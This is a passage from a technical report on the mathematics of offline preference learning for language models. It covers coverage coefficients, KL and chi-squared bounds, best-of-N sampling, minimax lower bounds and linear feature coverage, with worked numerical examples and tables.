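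Suppose the sampling policy gives a certain response with probability one in a million, while a comparator gives it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the sampling policy. The response's ratio is 10,000. It adds $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ to the average ratio but only $0.01 \times \log 10{,}000 \approx 0.09$ to the KL divergence. Including the other responses, $C_\pi \approx 101$ and $\text{KL} \approx 0.08$. If the sampling policy's probability were one in a trillion instead, $C_\pi$ would rise to 100 million and the KL divergence only to 0.22.

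According to *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), a limit on the KL divergence keeps every ratio finite, but a response's ratio can still be as large as about $e^{\text{KL}/\pi(y)}$. For the 1% response, this estimate is 3,700. The true ratio is larger by nearly a factor of $e$ because the other responses contribute a small negative amount to the divergence.

How much this matters depends on how much of the comparator's reward comes from the rare responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure coverage by the probability that a response drawn from the comparator has a ratio of at least $N$. They prove that

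$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} \ge N\right] \le \frac{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

In the example, with $N = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is 1.0%, which is exactly how often the comparator gives the rare response. A small KL divergence therefore limits how often badly covered responses occur. Removing the rare response from the comparator lowers its $C_\pi$ from 101 to 1 and its expected reward by at most 1% of the reward range, so a guarantee against the trimmed comparator is nearly as good as one against the original. But if the rare response is the only correct proof, that 1% may be the comparator's whole advantage over the sampling policy.

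### Four comparators for one prompt

Suppose the sampling policy gives a million different responses to a prompt, each equally often, and no two have the same reward. If the comparator is the sampling policy itself, every ratio is 1, so both coefficients are 1.

A second comparator draws only from the best 1% of responses. It gives each of them 100 times as often as the sampling policy does, so both coefficients are 100. Restricting a policy to its best fraction $\gamma$ always makes both coefficients $1/\gamma$, whichever responses are best. The same fraction determines how many samples it takes to draw a good response. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) assume in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that the reference policy gives a good response with probability at least $\gamma$. Then $(1/\gamma)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws include a good one with probability at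 least $1 - \varepsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 300 draws. Labels are needed only for the separate problem of recognising the good response among the 300.

Best-of-N sampling with the true rewards takes a short calculation. Let $u$ be the fraction of the sampling policy's responses that are worse than a given response. With continuous rewards, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The highest of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is also the ratio of the two policies at $u$. The ratio is largest at $u = 1$, where it equals $N$, and its average is

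$$C_\pi = \int_0^1 \left(N u^{N-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

For $N = 100$, the maximum is 100 and the average is about 50. The formula agrees with *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), which bounds the chi-squared divergence, without the factor of one half, by $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6, 44 times that of the comparator with the rare response, but its $C_\pi$ is only half as large. Best-of-100 closely resembles drawing from the best 2%, since both have a $C_\pi$ of about 50 and give responses that on average beat 99% of the sampling policy's.

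When a few responses account for most of the probability, Mroueh's expression is only an upper limit. In the three-proof example, if C contains a hidden mistake, best-of-100 returns A almost every time, and its coefficient is 2. If C is the elegant proof, best-of-100 finds it in about 10% of batches, and the coefficient is 11. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reports the same effect for KL divergence, which levels off in small examples while the usual formula keeps rising with N.

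The fourth comparator always gives one particular response, with sampling probability one in a million, so both of its coefficients are a million.

To turn coverage into a number of comparisons, take the sample size from the regret bound for chi-squared preference optimization and keep only the main factors:

$$n \approx \frac{C_\pi \log M}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of candidate policies or reward functions and $\varepsilon$ is the regret one is willing to accept. The table uses $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

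| Comparator | Maximum ratio | Average ratio | Comparisons needed, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy | 1 | 1 | 690 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 50 | 35,000 |
| Best 1% of responses | 100 | 100 | 69,000 |
| One response, one in a million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 690 million |

The last entry is more reasonable than it looks, because 690 million comparisons, with two responses each, include the one-in-a-million response about 1,400 times. Conversely, 100,000 comparisons are enough for comparators with an average ratio of up to about 145, such as a policy that draws from the best 0.7% of responses. The first entry is too high, because FREEHAND can match the sampling policy with no labels.

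These numbers are useful for comparing rows, but not for estimating how many preference comparisons to collect. The formula drops constants, the allowed probability of failure, and a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, that factor is $V_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}$. With $V_{\max} = 2R_{\max}$, the smallest value their analysis supports in general, it is about 220 when rewards span 1 and nearly 6 million when they span 3. Counting candidates is also crude for a neural network. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16 \text{ billion}}$ settings, so the logarithm of the count is about 11 billion instead of 6.9. Both corrections multiply every row equally, so competing with the one-in-a-million response still takes 10,000 times as many comparisons as competing with the best 1%.

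A coefficient of 100 for the best 1% of responses also doesn't show how good those responses are. If a weak model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, nearly all of its best 1% are wrong.

### Ratios multiply along a response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The ratio of the comparator's probability to the sampling policy's is therefore also a product over tokens. If the comparator is 1.05 times as likely as the sampling policy to produce each token of a 200-token response, it is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, times as likely to produce the whole response. For 2,000 tokens, the ratio is about $2.4 \times 10^{42}$.

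Not every token can become more likely, since the probabilities at each step must still sum to one. The average ratio grows exponentially all the same. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, study training that reuses responses from an earlier version of a policy and corrects for the change by weighting each response by this ratio. The variance of the weights under the earlier policy is $C_\pi - 1$. They show that if the token ratios are independent of one another,

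$$C_\pi = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left(1 + \chi^2_t\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\chi^2_t$ is the divergence at token $t$, without the factor of one half. Suppose that at every step the sampling policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and that the comparator chooses the first 61% of the time. Each step contributes a factor of about 1.048, so after 200 steps the average ratio is around 13,000. The KL divergence only adds up from step to step, and reaches about 5.

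This growth is also a practical problem in training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes whole-response likelihoods as too variable, and too wide in numerical range, to use directly. Common methods instead use each token's ratio separately or, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example where every token ratio is 1.05, both methods would give 1.05, even though the whole response had become 17,000 times as likely.

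Coverage depends on the number of steps at which the policies differ, so long responses can still be covered. If the comparator in the two-token example favours the first token at only 20 of the 200 steps, its average ratio is about 2.6. If a comparator instead selects among whole responses, the coefficient need not grow with length at all. Drawing from the best 1% gives a coefficient of 100 whether responses have 20 tokens or 20,000, because the average change per token shrinks as the response gets longer.

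Experimental evidence also suggests that longer responses need not have more extreme ratios. Chen and colleagues trained models by next-token prediction on a graph-reasoning task and varied the length of the answers. The KL divergence between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to length, but the share of responses with a ratio above a fixed threshold did not grow. This result concerns how well a trained model covers the data it learned from, so it doesn't show that the model covers a policy that is much better than that data.

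### The KL-regularised optimum as comparator

Many papers measure regret against the policy that maximises true reward minus a KL penalty. If the reference policy also produced the data, the ratio for this comparator is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{e^{r^*(y)/\eta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\left[e^{r^*(y')/\eta}\right]},$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. When rewards span a finite range $R$, no ratio can exceed $e^{R/\eta}$. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, note that the data therefore cover this comparator automatically, in the sense that its coefficient is finite.

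A finite coefficient can still be too large to be useful. The table shows this for the three proofs when C is the elegant one and the rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. The last column uses the same formula and settings as the table of four comparators.

| Penalty $\eta$ | Upper limit $e^{R/\eta}$ | Maximum ratio | Average ratio | Expected true reward | Comparisons needed, without constants |
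|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 1.3 | 0.76 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 403 | 88 | 9.0 | 1.07 | 6,200 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million | 978 | 956 | 2.96 | 660,000 |

With a strong penalty, the comparator is easy to compete with because it stays close to the reference, whose expected reward is 0.50. Most of the possible improvement comes from giving C more often, which also raises the coefficient. In the last row, the ratios stay far below the upper limit only because C has a sampling probability of 0.001, so no policy can give it more than 1,000 times as often.

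Individual long responses are usually much rarer, so this ceiling gives little protection. The average ratio can reach about a quarter of $e^{R/\eta}$ when the best responses together have a sampling probability of about $e^{-R/\eta}$ and all the others have the lowest reward. Huang and colleagues describe a penalty of 0.05 as a standard choice for DPO. With rewards that span only 1, the upper limit is $e^{20}$, or 485 million, and the average ratio can be as high as 120 million. The simplified formula then gives a requirement of about 84 billion comparisons.

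Hao and colleagues show that, in problems with a finite table of states and actions, including the penalty in the regret reduces the data needed to reach regret $\varepsilon$ from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$. Without pessimism, their method needs an amount of data exponential in $1/\eta$ and in the square of the number of steps, and adding pessimism removes this exponential factor. With or without pessimism, the maximum coverage coefficient of the regularised optimum, measured over states and actions, still multiplies the amount of data.

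If another model produced the data, the coefficients may be infinite. The regularised optimum can produce every response that the reference policy can, including any that the sampling policy never produces. Engineers often sample with a cut-off that excludes the least likely tokens at each step, which gives many responses zero probability. Both coefficients are infinite for any comparator that can produce one of those responses.

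## Whether any offline method can escape the limit

When the comparator's coefficient is infinite, the pessimistic bound guarantees nothing, but a better method might still exist. Ruling one out requires a minimax lower bound, which proves that every algorithm has at least a certain regret on some problem in a given class. The usual proof constructs two problems that produce the same or nearly the same data but have different best policies.

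### Two problems with the same data

Suppose a prompt has a common response $a$ and a rare response $b$. The reward of $a$ is 0. In the first problem the reward of $b$ is $g$, and in the second it is $-g$. A trained policy that gives $b$ with probability $q$ then has these regrets against the best policy:

$$\text{first problem: } (1-q)\,g, \qquad \text{second problem: } q\,g.$$

The two regrets always add up to $g$. If the sampling policy never gives $b$, the labels have the same distribution in both problems, since none of them involves $b$. Any algorithm, randomised or not, therefore gives $b$ equally often on average in the two problems. Its expected regrets add up to $g$, so at least one of them is $g/2$ or more, however many comparisons the data contains.

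The same reasoning applies to a dataset that happens to lack $b$. In the three-proof example, C has a reward of 3 if it is elegant and −1 if it hides a mistake, which is 2 above or 2 below A's reward of 1. On any dataset without C, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 1 in one of these two cases.

If the reference policy always gives $a$, so does the pessimistic learner. As guaranteed, it has no regret against always giving $a$ in either problem, but in the first problem its regret against always giving $b$ is $g$.

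Pessimism does not minimize worst-case regret, though. A policy that gives $a$ and $b$ equally often has a regret of $g/2$ against the best policy in both problems, which is half the worst-case regret of the pessimistic policy. But in the second problem it is also $g/2$ worse than the policy that produced the data. The case for pessimism therefore depends on wanting to do at least as well as the covered policies, even if that means a larger possible regret against the others.

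### When the rare response sometimes appears

Now suppose the sampling policy gives $b$ with probability $1/C$. The always-$b$ comparator then has a response coverage coefficient of exactly $C$, whether one takes the maximum or the average ratio. The engineers draw $n$ pairs, including pairs with two copies of the same response. If $n$ counted only the informative pairs, it would leave out the extra draws needed to find them.

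A pair contains both responses with probability $2(1/C)(1-1/C)$, which is less than $2/C$. For such a pair, the judge prefers $b$ with probability $\sigma(g)$ in the first problem and $\sigma(-g)$ in the second. The KL divergence between these two label distributions measures how much one label helps to tell the problems apart:

$$\text{KL} = g\,\big(2\sigma(g) - 1\big) = g \tanh(g/2) \le \frac{g^2}{2}.$$

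Multiplying by the chance of an informative pair gives at most $g^2/C$ per comparison, and at most $ng^2/C$ for the whole dataset. By Pinsker's inequality, the average probability of giving $b$ can then differ between the two problems by at most $\sqrt{ng^2/(2C)}$. The two expected regrets add up to $g$ times one minus that difference, so

$$\text{larger expected regret} \;\ge\; \frac{g}{2}\left(1 - g\sqrt{\frac{n}{2C}}\right).$$

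With a small gap, choosing the wrong response costs little. With a large gap, the labels soon reveal which response is better. The bound is highest in between, at $g = \sqrt{C/(2n)}$, where it equals

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}} \approx 0.18\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

For $C = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the hardest gap is 0.224 and the regret is at least 0.056. Only about 20 of the 10,000 pairs contain both responses. On average, the judge prefers $b$ in 11 of these 20 pairs in the first problem and in 9 in the second, but chance alone makes each count vary with a standard deviation of 2.2.

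A majority vote over the informative pairs picks the wrong response about 31% of the time, which gives an expected regret of about 0.07. Its expected regret is highest, just under 0.08, when the gap is about 0.34. A better algorithm could therefore reduce the worst-case regret only from about 0.08 to a value above 0.056.

With so few informative labels, both signs of the gap usually remain plausible at a tolerance of 2. FREEHAND then gives $b$ as often as the reference does, one time in a thousand. Its regret against always giving $a$ is at most 0.0002, but in the first problem its regret against always giving $b$ is about 0.22.

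### The published worst-case bound

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the same two problems to prove a general theorem. For every $C > 1$ and every response length, there is a distribution for the second response in each pair such that

$$\inf_{\hat\pi}\ \sup_{C^{\max}_{\pi^*} \le C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Regret}(\hat\pi; \pi^*)\big] \;\gtrsim\; \min\left\{C - 1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}}\right\}.$$

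The infimum runs over all algorithms, including those that know this distribution. The supremum runs over all problems in which the best policy $\pi^*$ gives no response more than $C$ times as often as the distribution that generates the first response in each pair. The symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. The published proof uses a looser inequality than Pinsker's here, and its constants give 0.016 for the example above instead of 0.056.

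The bound is zero at $C = 1$, where the first response in each pair comes from the best policy and copying it has no regret. For larger $C$, the bound grows with $\sqrt{C/n}$, as FREEHAND's upper bound does when the reward class allows every possible function. The two bounds therefore match in their dependence on coverage and sample size once $n$ is large, but they differ in the factor $\kappa$ and the complexity of the reward class.

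The order of the infimum and supremum matters because each algorithm has some hard problem, but no single problem is hard for all algorithms. For example, an algorithm that always gives $b$ has no regret in the first problem. The hard problem also changes with the amount of data. At $C = 1{,}000$, the hardest gap is 0.224 for 10,000 pairs and 0.022 for a million.

### When the gap stays fixed

In any one problem, the gap doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, and regret can then fall much faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Chen and Tan, in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that rewards are linear in known features and give each problem a hardness $h$. For each suboptimal response, they divide a measure of how noisily the comparisons estimate its difference from the best response by the square of the gap between the two. The hardness is the largest of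 these values. With only the responses $a$ and $b$, it comes to

$$h \approx \frac{C}{2g^2}.$$

Their algorithm's expected regret is at most $\exp(-n/(c_1 h))$ once $n$ is large enough, where $c_1$ depends only on the range of the rewards. Their lower bound has the same form and applies to any problem where one response is at least four times as hard to rule out as every other. Each such problem has a counterpart with the same features and pairs but different rewards, whose hardness is between $h$ and $8h$. For all sufficiently large $n$, any algorithm's expected regrets on the two problems add up to at least $\exp(-n/(c_2 h))$. So no algorithm can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor across all problems.

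With a gap of 1 and $C = 1{,}000$, the hardness is 500. Majority voting then has a regret of about 0.017 after 10,000 pairs and 0.0014 after 20,000, while the worst-case bound falls only from 0.056 to 0.040. The two results are compatible because the worst-case problem changes with the sample size. Putting the hardest gap $g = \sqrt{C/(2n)}$ into the formula for hardness gives $h = n$, so the data are always barely sufficient for the worst-case problem.

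The exponential bound depends just as much on coverage. If $b$ were ten times rarer, reaching the same regret would take ten times as many pairs. If $b$ never appears, regret may not decay at all. Chen and Tan prove this for linear rewards. Suppose the difference in features between two responses to a prompt is not a weighted sum of the feature differences between responses the judge has compared. Then there is another problem with the same features and pairs such that no algorithm's regret goes to zero on both problems.

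### Faster rates with a drift penalty

Regret can also fall faster if it includes the KL penalty for drift, as Hao and colleagues found. Let $\pi_\eta$ be the regularised optimum and $J_\eta$ the penalised objective that it maximises. Substituting the formula for $\pi_\eta$ gives an exact expression for the regret:

$$J_\eta(\pi_\eta) - J_\eta(\hat\pi) = \eta\,\text{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_\eta).$$

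If $\hat\pi$ optimises a fitted reward with small errors $e(y)$, the right-hand side is approximately $\text{Var}_{\pi_\eta}(e)/(2\eta)$. Regret therefore scales with the square of the errors, and it falls as $1/n$ when the mean squared error on the data does. But the variance is taken over the comparator's responses, where the mean squared error can be up to $C$ times as large as on the data. The regret can then be of order $C/(\eta n)$, which still depends on coverage.

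Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, prove that no algorithm can remove this factor. They study $S$ prompts with $A$ possible responses each, where the learner observes noisy rewards between 0 and 1 instead of comparisons, and the reference policy also produces the data. In this report's notation, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

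$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC}{\eta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\right\}.$$

Here $C$ is an upper bound on the ratio of $\pi_\eta$ to the reference. The lower bounds require at least three responses per prompt and a $C$ of at most about $e^{1/(4\eta)}$ or $e^{1/(2\eta)}$, depending on the strength of the penalty. A pessimistic algorithm achieves both rates.

The faster rate begins when $n$ exceeds about $SAC/\eta^2$. For one prompt, three responses, $C = 1{,}000$ and a penalty of $\eta = 0.035$, this threshold is 2.4 million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 24 million labels, the formula gives a regret of 0.0036, compared with 0.011 at the slower rate. At either rate, a comparator with ten times the coefficient needs ten times as much data for the same regret.

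Because of the factor $A$, a small coefficient $C$ isn't enough when the rewards of different responses are unrelated. In the hard problem for a weak penalty, responses are sampled uniformly, and two-thirds of them are slightly worse than the rest. The regularised optimum spreads its probability over the better third, so $C$ is only about 3. But each response appears in only about $n/A$ labels, and the regret is still of order $\sqrt{A/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

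Ji and colleagues list one upper bound for comparison data that contains no coverage coefficient. The bound comes from a greedy method by Wu and colleagues (2025) and instead contains the factor $e^{1/\eta}$, which is the highest value the coefficient can take when rewards span a range of 1.

The faster rates apply to $J_\eta$, which is the expected reward minus the penalty. Near the regularised optimum, a small change in the policy changes both terms by almost equal amounts, so $J_\eta$ barely changes. The expected true reward alone can still fall short of the comparator's by order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

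*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Kim and colleagues, has a lower bound for comparison data with the same regularised optimum as its target. There is one prompt with $d$ responses, and every pair comes from the starting policy. For any way of estimating the target policy from $n$ labels, there is a nearly uniform target for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_\eta \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big] \;\gtrsim\; \min\left\{\frac{C}{n},\ \frac{1}{d^2}\right\}.$$

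In this theorem, $C$ measures how poorly a starting policy can cover the target policy's features when the two policies' parameters are within a distance $R$ of each other, and $C$ grows as $e^R$. The hard starting policy gives one response most of the time and all the others equally rarely, so the learner has to find each of the rare ones. Earlier proofs showed that a learner may need about $C$ samples to see a good response even once. This theorem also shows how slowly the error falls after that.

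The theorem bounds the distance to a target policy, not the regret. The identity above uses the KL divergence in the other direction, but the two directions are nearly equal for policies that are close together. The result depends on all pairs coming from the starting policy. The same paper proves much faster convergence for a learner that collects new comparisons as its policy improves.

| Source | Problem class | Comparator | Lower bound, without constants | Matching upper bound? |
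|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Comparisons, with maximum ratio at most $C$ | Best policy | $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $C \ge 2$ and large $n$ | Yes, in $C$ and $n$ |
| Chen and Tan | Comparisons, with linear rewards and fixed gaps | Best response to each prompt | $\exp(-n/(c_2h))$, for the sum over two problems | Yes, up to a constant in the exponent |
| Kim and colleagues | Comparisons sampled from the starting policy | Regularised optimum | KL divergence of $C/n$, up to $1/d^2$ | Yes, for nearly uniform targets |
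| Ji and colleagues, strong penalty | Observed rewards for $S$ prompts and $A$ responses | Regularised optimum | $SAC/(\eta n)$ | Yes, up to logarithms |
| Ji and colleagues, weak penalty | Same | Regularised optimum | $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ | Yes, up to logarithms |

### Covering every step without covering the whole response

The ratios in these bounds compare whole responses and can grow exponentially with response length. Much of offline reinforcement learning uses a milder, per-step coefficient, which is the largest ratio over all steps between how often the comparator and the data reach a given state and take a given action there.

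Zhan and colleagues state that a per-step coefficient of $C$ is compatible with a whole-response coefficient of $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. This happens, for example, if the sampling policy makes the right choice with probability $1/C$ at each step, independently of its other choices. With a per-step coefficient of 2 and 20 steps, the policy makes all 20 right choices only about once in a million attempts. In the more extreme example in their proof, the whole-response coefficient is infinite.

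They then prove that per-step coverage alone can't guarantee learning from comparisons, even if the reward is a sum over steps. In their example, the last two steps each allow a choice between $x$ and $y$, and the data contain only the sequences $xy$ and $yx$. Each $x$ earns 1 and each $y$ earns 0 in one problem, and these rewards are reversed in the other. If the two sequences are equally common, each choice appears half the time at each step, so the per-step coefficient is 2.

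Every sequence in the data has reward 1 in both problems, so the judge's labels are coin flips and can't be used to tell the problems apart. But the best sequence, with reward 2, is $xx$ in the first problem and $yy$ in the second. Any policy's regrets in the two problems add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, however many comparisons there are. The published theorem covers every $C > 1$ and every length of at least two steps, and its lower bound is a constant times $\min\{C-1, 1\}$, which does not depend on the sample size.

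Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, seem to prove the opposite. Their pessimistic algorithm also learns from comparisons of whole trajectories, with rewards that add up over steps. Yet its regret is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{n}},$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the judge's choice model, where $C_{\text{step}}$ is the best policy's per-step coefficient. The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true step rewards and that the class of value functions is rich enough for the algorithm's step-by-step calculations.

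Both theorems have additive rewards, but they differ in how the data arise, and this reconciles the results. Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in a pair come from the same Markov policy, one whose choice at each step depends only on the current state. If the state doesn't record the first choice, a Markov policy makes the two choices independently. A policy that produces both $xy$ and $yx$ must then also produce $xx$ and $yy$, and comparisons between $xx$ and $yy$ quickly show which problem is the real one. If the state does record the first choice, a Markov policy can produce $xy$ and $yx$ without $xx$ or $yy$. The data then never contain the choice of $x$ after an earlier $x$, so the per-step coefficient of the best policy is infinite and the upper bound gives no guarantee.

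Independent choices help because errors at different steps can't systematically cancel. In the hard example, a reward function can be wrong by 1 at one step and by −1 at the next and still predict every total in the data correctly. With one state per step and independent choices, the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances at each step, so a reward function that predicts totals well must be accurate at every step, apart from constants that don't affect comparisons. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error on the comparator to $\sqrt{HC_{\text{step}}}$ times the error on the data. For 20 steps and a coefficient of 2, this factor is 6.3, compared with 1,024 if the reward could be any function of the whole sequence.

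The result may not help with language models. If the state is everything written so far, the state and action at the last token make up the whole response, and the largest per-step ratio equals the largest whole-response ratio. Per-step coverage is milder only when different beginnings lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach one position by several routes.

It also matters that the rewards add up. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a proof that a single wrong step would invalidate. The data record only the outcome of each whole attempt. They construct problems with a per-step coefficient of at most 2 in which every algorithm's worst-case expected regret is at least

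$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

Getting regret below 1/8 therefore takes more than $2^{H-2}$ attempts, which is about 260,000 for 20 steps and 270 million for 30. Nearly all attempts fail somewhere, and a failure gives almost no information about which steps were right.

### What the lower bounds take for granted

The two-problem argument's bound of $g/2$ is for the worse of the two problems, and average regret can be much lower. Suppose past experience shows that rare responses of a certain kind are worse than the common response $a$ nine times out of ten. Always giving $a$ then has an average regret of $0.1g$. None of the theorems rules this out, but the experience has to come from outside the preference data. If that experience is wrong about the prompts that matter, the worst-case bound is again the relevant one.

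The engineers also can't choose which pairs the judge sees. If they could put $a$ and $b$ in all 10,000 pairs, the same calculation would give a lower bound of 0.0025 instead of 0.056. The regret is large because 9,980 of the labels are for pairs that can't distinguish the two problems, not because $b$ is especially hard to judge.

Finally, the learner must consider both reward functions possible. A reward class that ties $b$ to responses the judge has compared, as in Zhu and colleagues' problem with four responses, can rule out one of them before the learner sees any labels. If it rules out the true one, the learner confidently gives the wrong response and has a regret of $g$, twice that of choosing at random.

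## Computing coverage from features of responses

The two-problem argument can fail when the reward class is restricted, because a label on one pair also constrains the rewards of responses outside that pair.

Suppose proofs of the prime theorem differ in two features: whether they justify every step and whether they define their notation. A bare proof, P, does neither. Half of the engineers' pairs compare P with a proof that only justifies its steps, and the other half compare P with a proof that only defines its notation. If a proof's reward is a weighted sum of its features, the first half of the labels measures the weight on justified steps and the second half measures the weight on defined notation. The reward of a proof that does both exceeds P's by the sum of these weights, so the labels determine it even though the sampling policy never produced such a proof.

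This works only because the reward class excludes interactions between features. If the reward could be any function of the two features, a response with both might be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values, and we couldn't tell which from the labels.

### The formula for linear rewards

The coefficient $D_\pi$ in the regret bound of *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* already depends on the reward class, because it is the worst-case ratio, over all functions in the class, of the error on the comparator to the error on the data. Removing functions from the class therefore cannot increase $D_\pi$.

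If rewards are linear, a function's error on a response is $w^\top \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is the list of features and $w$ is the error in the weights. The coefficient then depends only on a vector and a matrix:

$$v_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi(y)], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))^\top\big].$$

The vector is the difference between the comparator's average features and the reference's. The matrix, in which $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses in a pair, records how much the pairs vary each feature, and which features they vary together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

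$$D_\pi^2 = \sup_w \frac{(w^\top v_\pi)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w} = v_\pi^\top \Sigma^{-1} v_\pi.$$

The worst error $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v_\pi$. The length of $w$ cancels, so the formula is exact as long as the class contains weights that differ slightly from the true weights in that direction.

In the example, let the reference policy always give P and the comparator always give the proof that does both. Each feature differs by 1 in half of the pairs, so $\Sigma$ has ½ in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The vector $v_\pi$ is $(1, 1)$, and

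$$D_\pi^2 = \frac{1^2}{1/2} + \frac{1^2}{1/2} = 4.$$

If every pair had compared the new proof with P directly, $D_\pi^2$ would be 1, so learning the new proof's value from separate features takes about four times as many labels for the same regret bound. The response coverage coefficient, by contrast, is infinite.

Suppose there is a third feature, whether the proof uses an unfamiliar method, and one pair in a thousand compares P with a proof that differs only in this feature. The other pairs still divide equally between the first two features. In the table, response coverage is relative to the policy that supplies the proofs compared with P.

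| What the comparator's proof does | Response coverage $C$ | Feature coverage $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies its steps | 2 | 2 |
| Justifies its steps and defines its notation | Infinite | 4 |
| Uses an unfamiliar method | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All three | Infinite | 1,004 |

Without that one pair in a thousand, $D^2$ would be infinite in the last two rows. Two reward functions could then agree on every pair but disagree about the unfamiliar method. Chen and Tan proved that regret may never go to zero in this situation.

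The formula also accounts for the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues. Suppose response 3 is the reference and appears in only one of 6,400 comparisons. The unsampled response 4 differs from it only in the heavily tested feature, so its $D^2$ is about 1. Response 1 differs from response 3 in both features, and its $D^2$ is about 6,401. With $n$ comparisons, response 1's $D^2$ is about $n + 1$, so further comparisons of the first two responses never tighten its bound.

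$D^2$ also depends on how far the comparator's responses are from the reference's. If the pairs vary a feature by 1 unit, a difference of 3 units in that feature between the comparator's responses and the reference's makes $D^2$ nine times as large as a difference of 1 unit would.

Engineers can estimate $v_\pi$ and $\Sigma$ without labels by averaging over the features of the paired responses and of samples from the comparator and the reference. But a language model's feature list has thousands of entries, and if the pairs don't vary in some direction, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to make it invertible. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a feature that no pair varies gets a $D^2$ of 1,000, the same as if one pair in a thousand had varied it. This finite value is misleading, because the penalty in their algorithm multiplies $D$ by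 a radius of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\lambda}B$, where $B$ caps the size of the weights. The penalty for that feature therefore never falls below a constant times $B$, even with more labels.

### When feature coverage and response coverage differ

Zhan and colleagues show that $D_\pi^2$ is at most the maximum response ratio if the reference policy supplies the second response in each pair. They identify the class of all reward functions as the worst case, where the two notions coincide. In that class, each response has an independent reward, so labels on one response carry no information about another.

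How closely $D_\pi^2$ matches the average ratio $C_\pi$ depends on how the engineers draw the pairs. If the second response is always P, $D_\pi^2$ for the class of all functions equals $C_\pi$ for any comparator that never gives P. If both responses are drawn independently from the reference policy, $D_\pi^2$ equals $(C_\pi - 1)/2$, which is the chi-squared divergence that Huang and colleagues penalise. Independent sampling gives a $D_\pi$ of 22.3 for the always-C policy in the original three-proof example, below the earlier limit of 31.6.

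With a smaller class, response coverage can overstate the difficulty by any factor. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Both true reward weights are 1, and the learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. The reference policy gives the last response with probability $1/C$ and the other two equally often. The comparator maximises reward minus a forward KL penalty, which grows when a policy drops responses that the reference gives. When the penalty is weak, the comparator gives the last response at least half the time, so the maximum ratio of its probabilities to the reference's is at least $C/2$. But the two common responses are enough to determine both weights. The paper bounds the feature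 coefficient by 16 for every $C$, and an exact calculation gives less than 4.

The same paper constructs problems in which $D^2$ is larger than $C$ by a factor proportional to the number of features. Suppose there are 101 responses, each with its own feature. The reference gives one response 90% of the time and each of the other 100 with probability 0.001. Fifty of these rare responses are good, and the comparator chooses uniformly among them. It gives each one 20 times as often as the reference does, so $C$ is 20. The paper's $D^2$ is 1,000.

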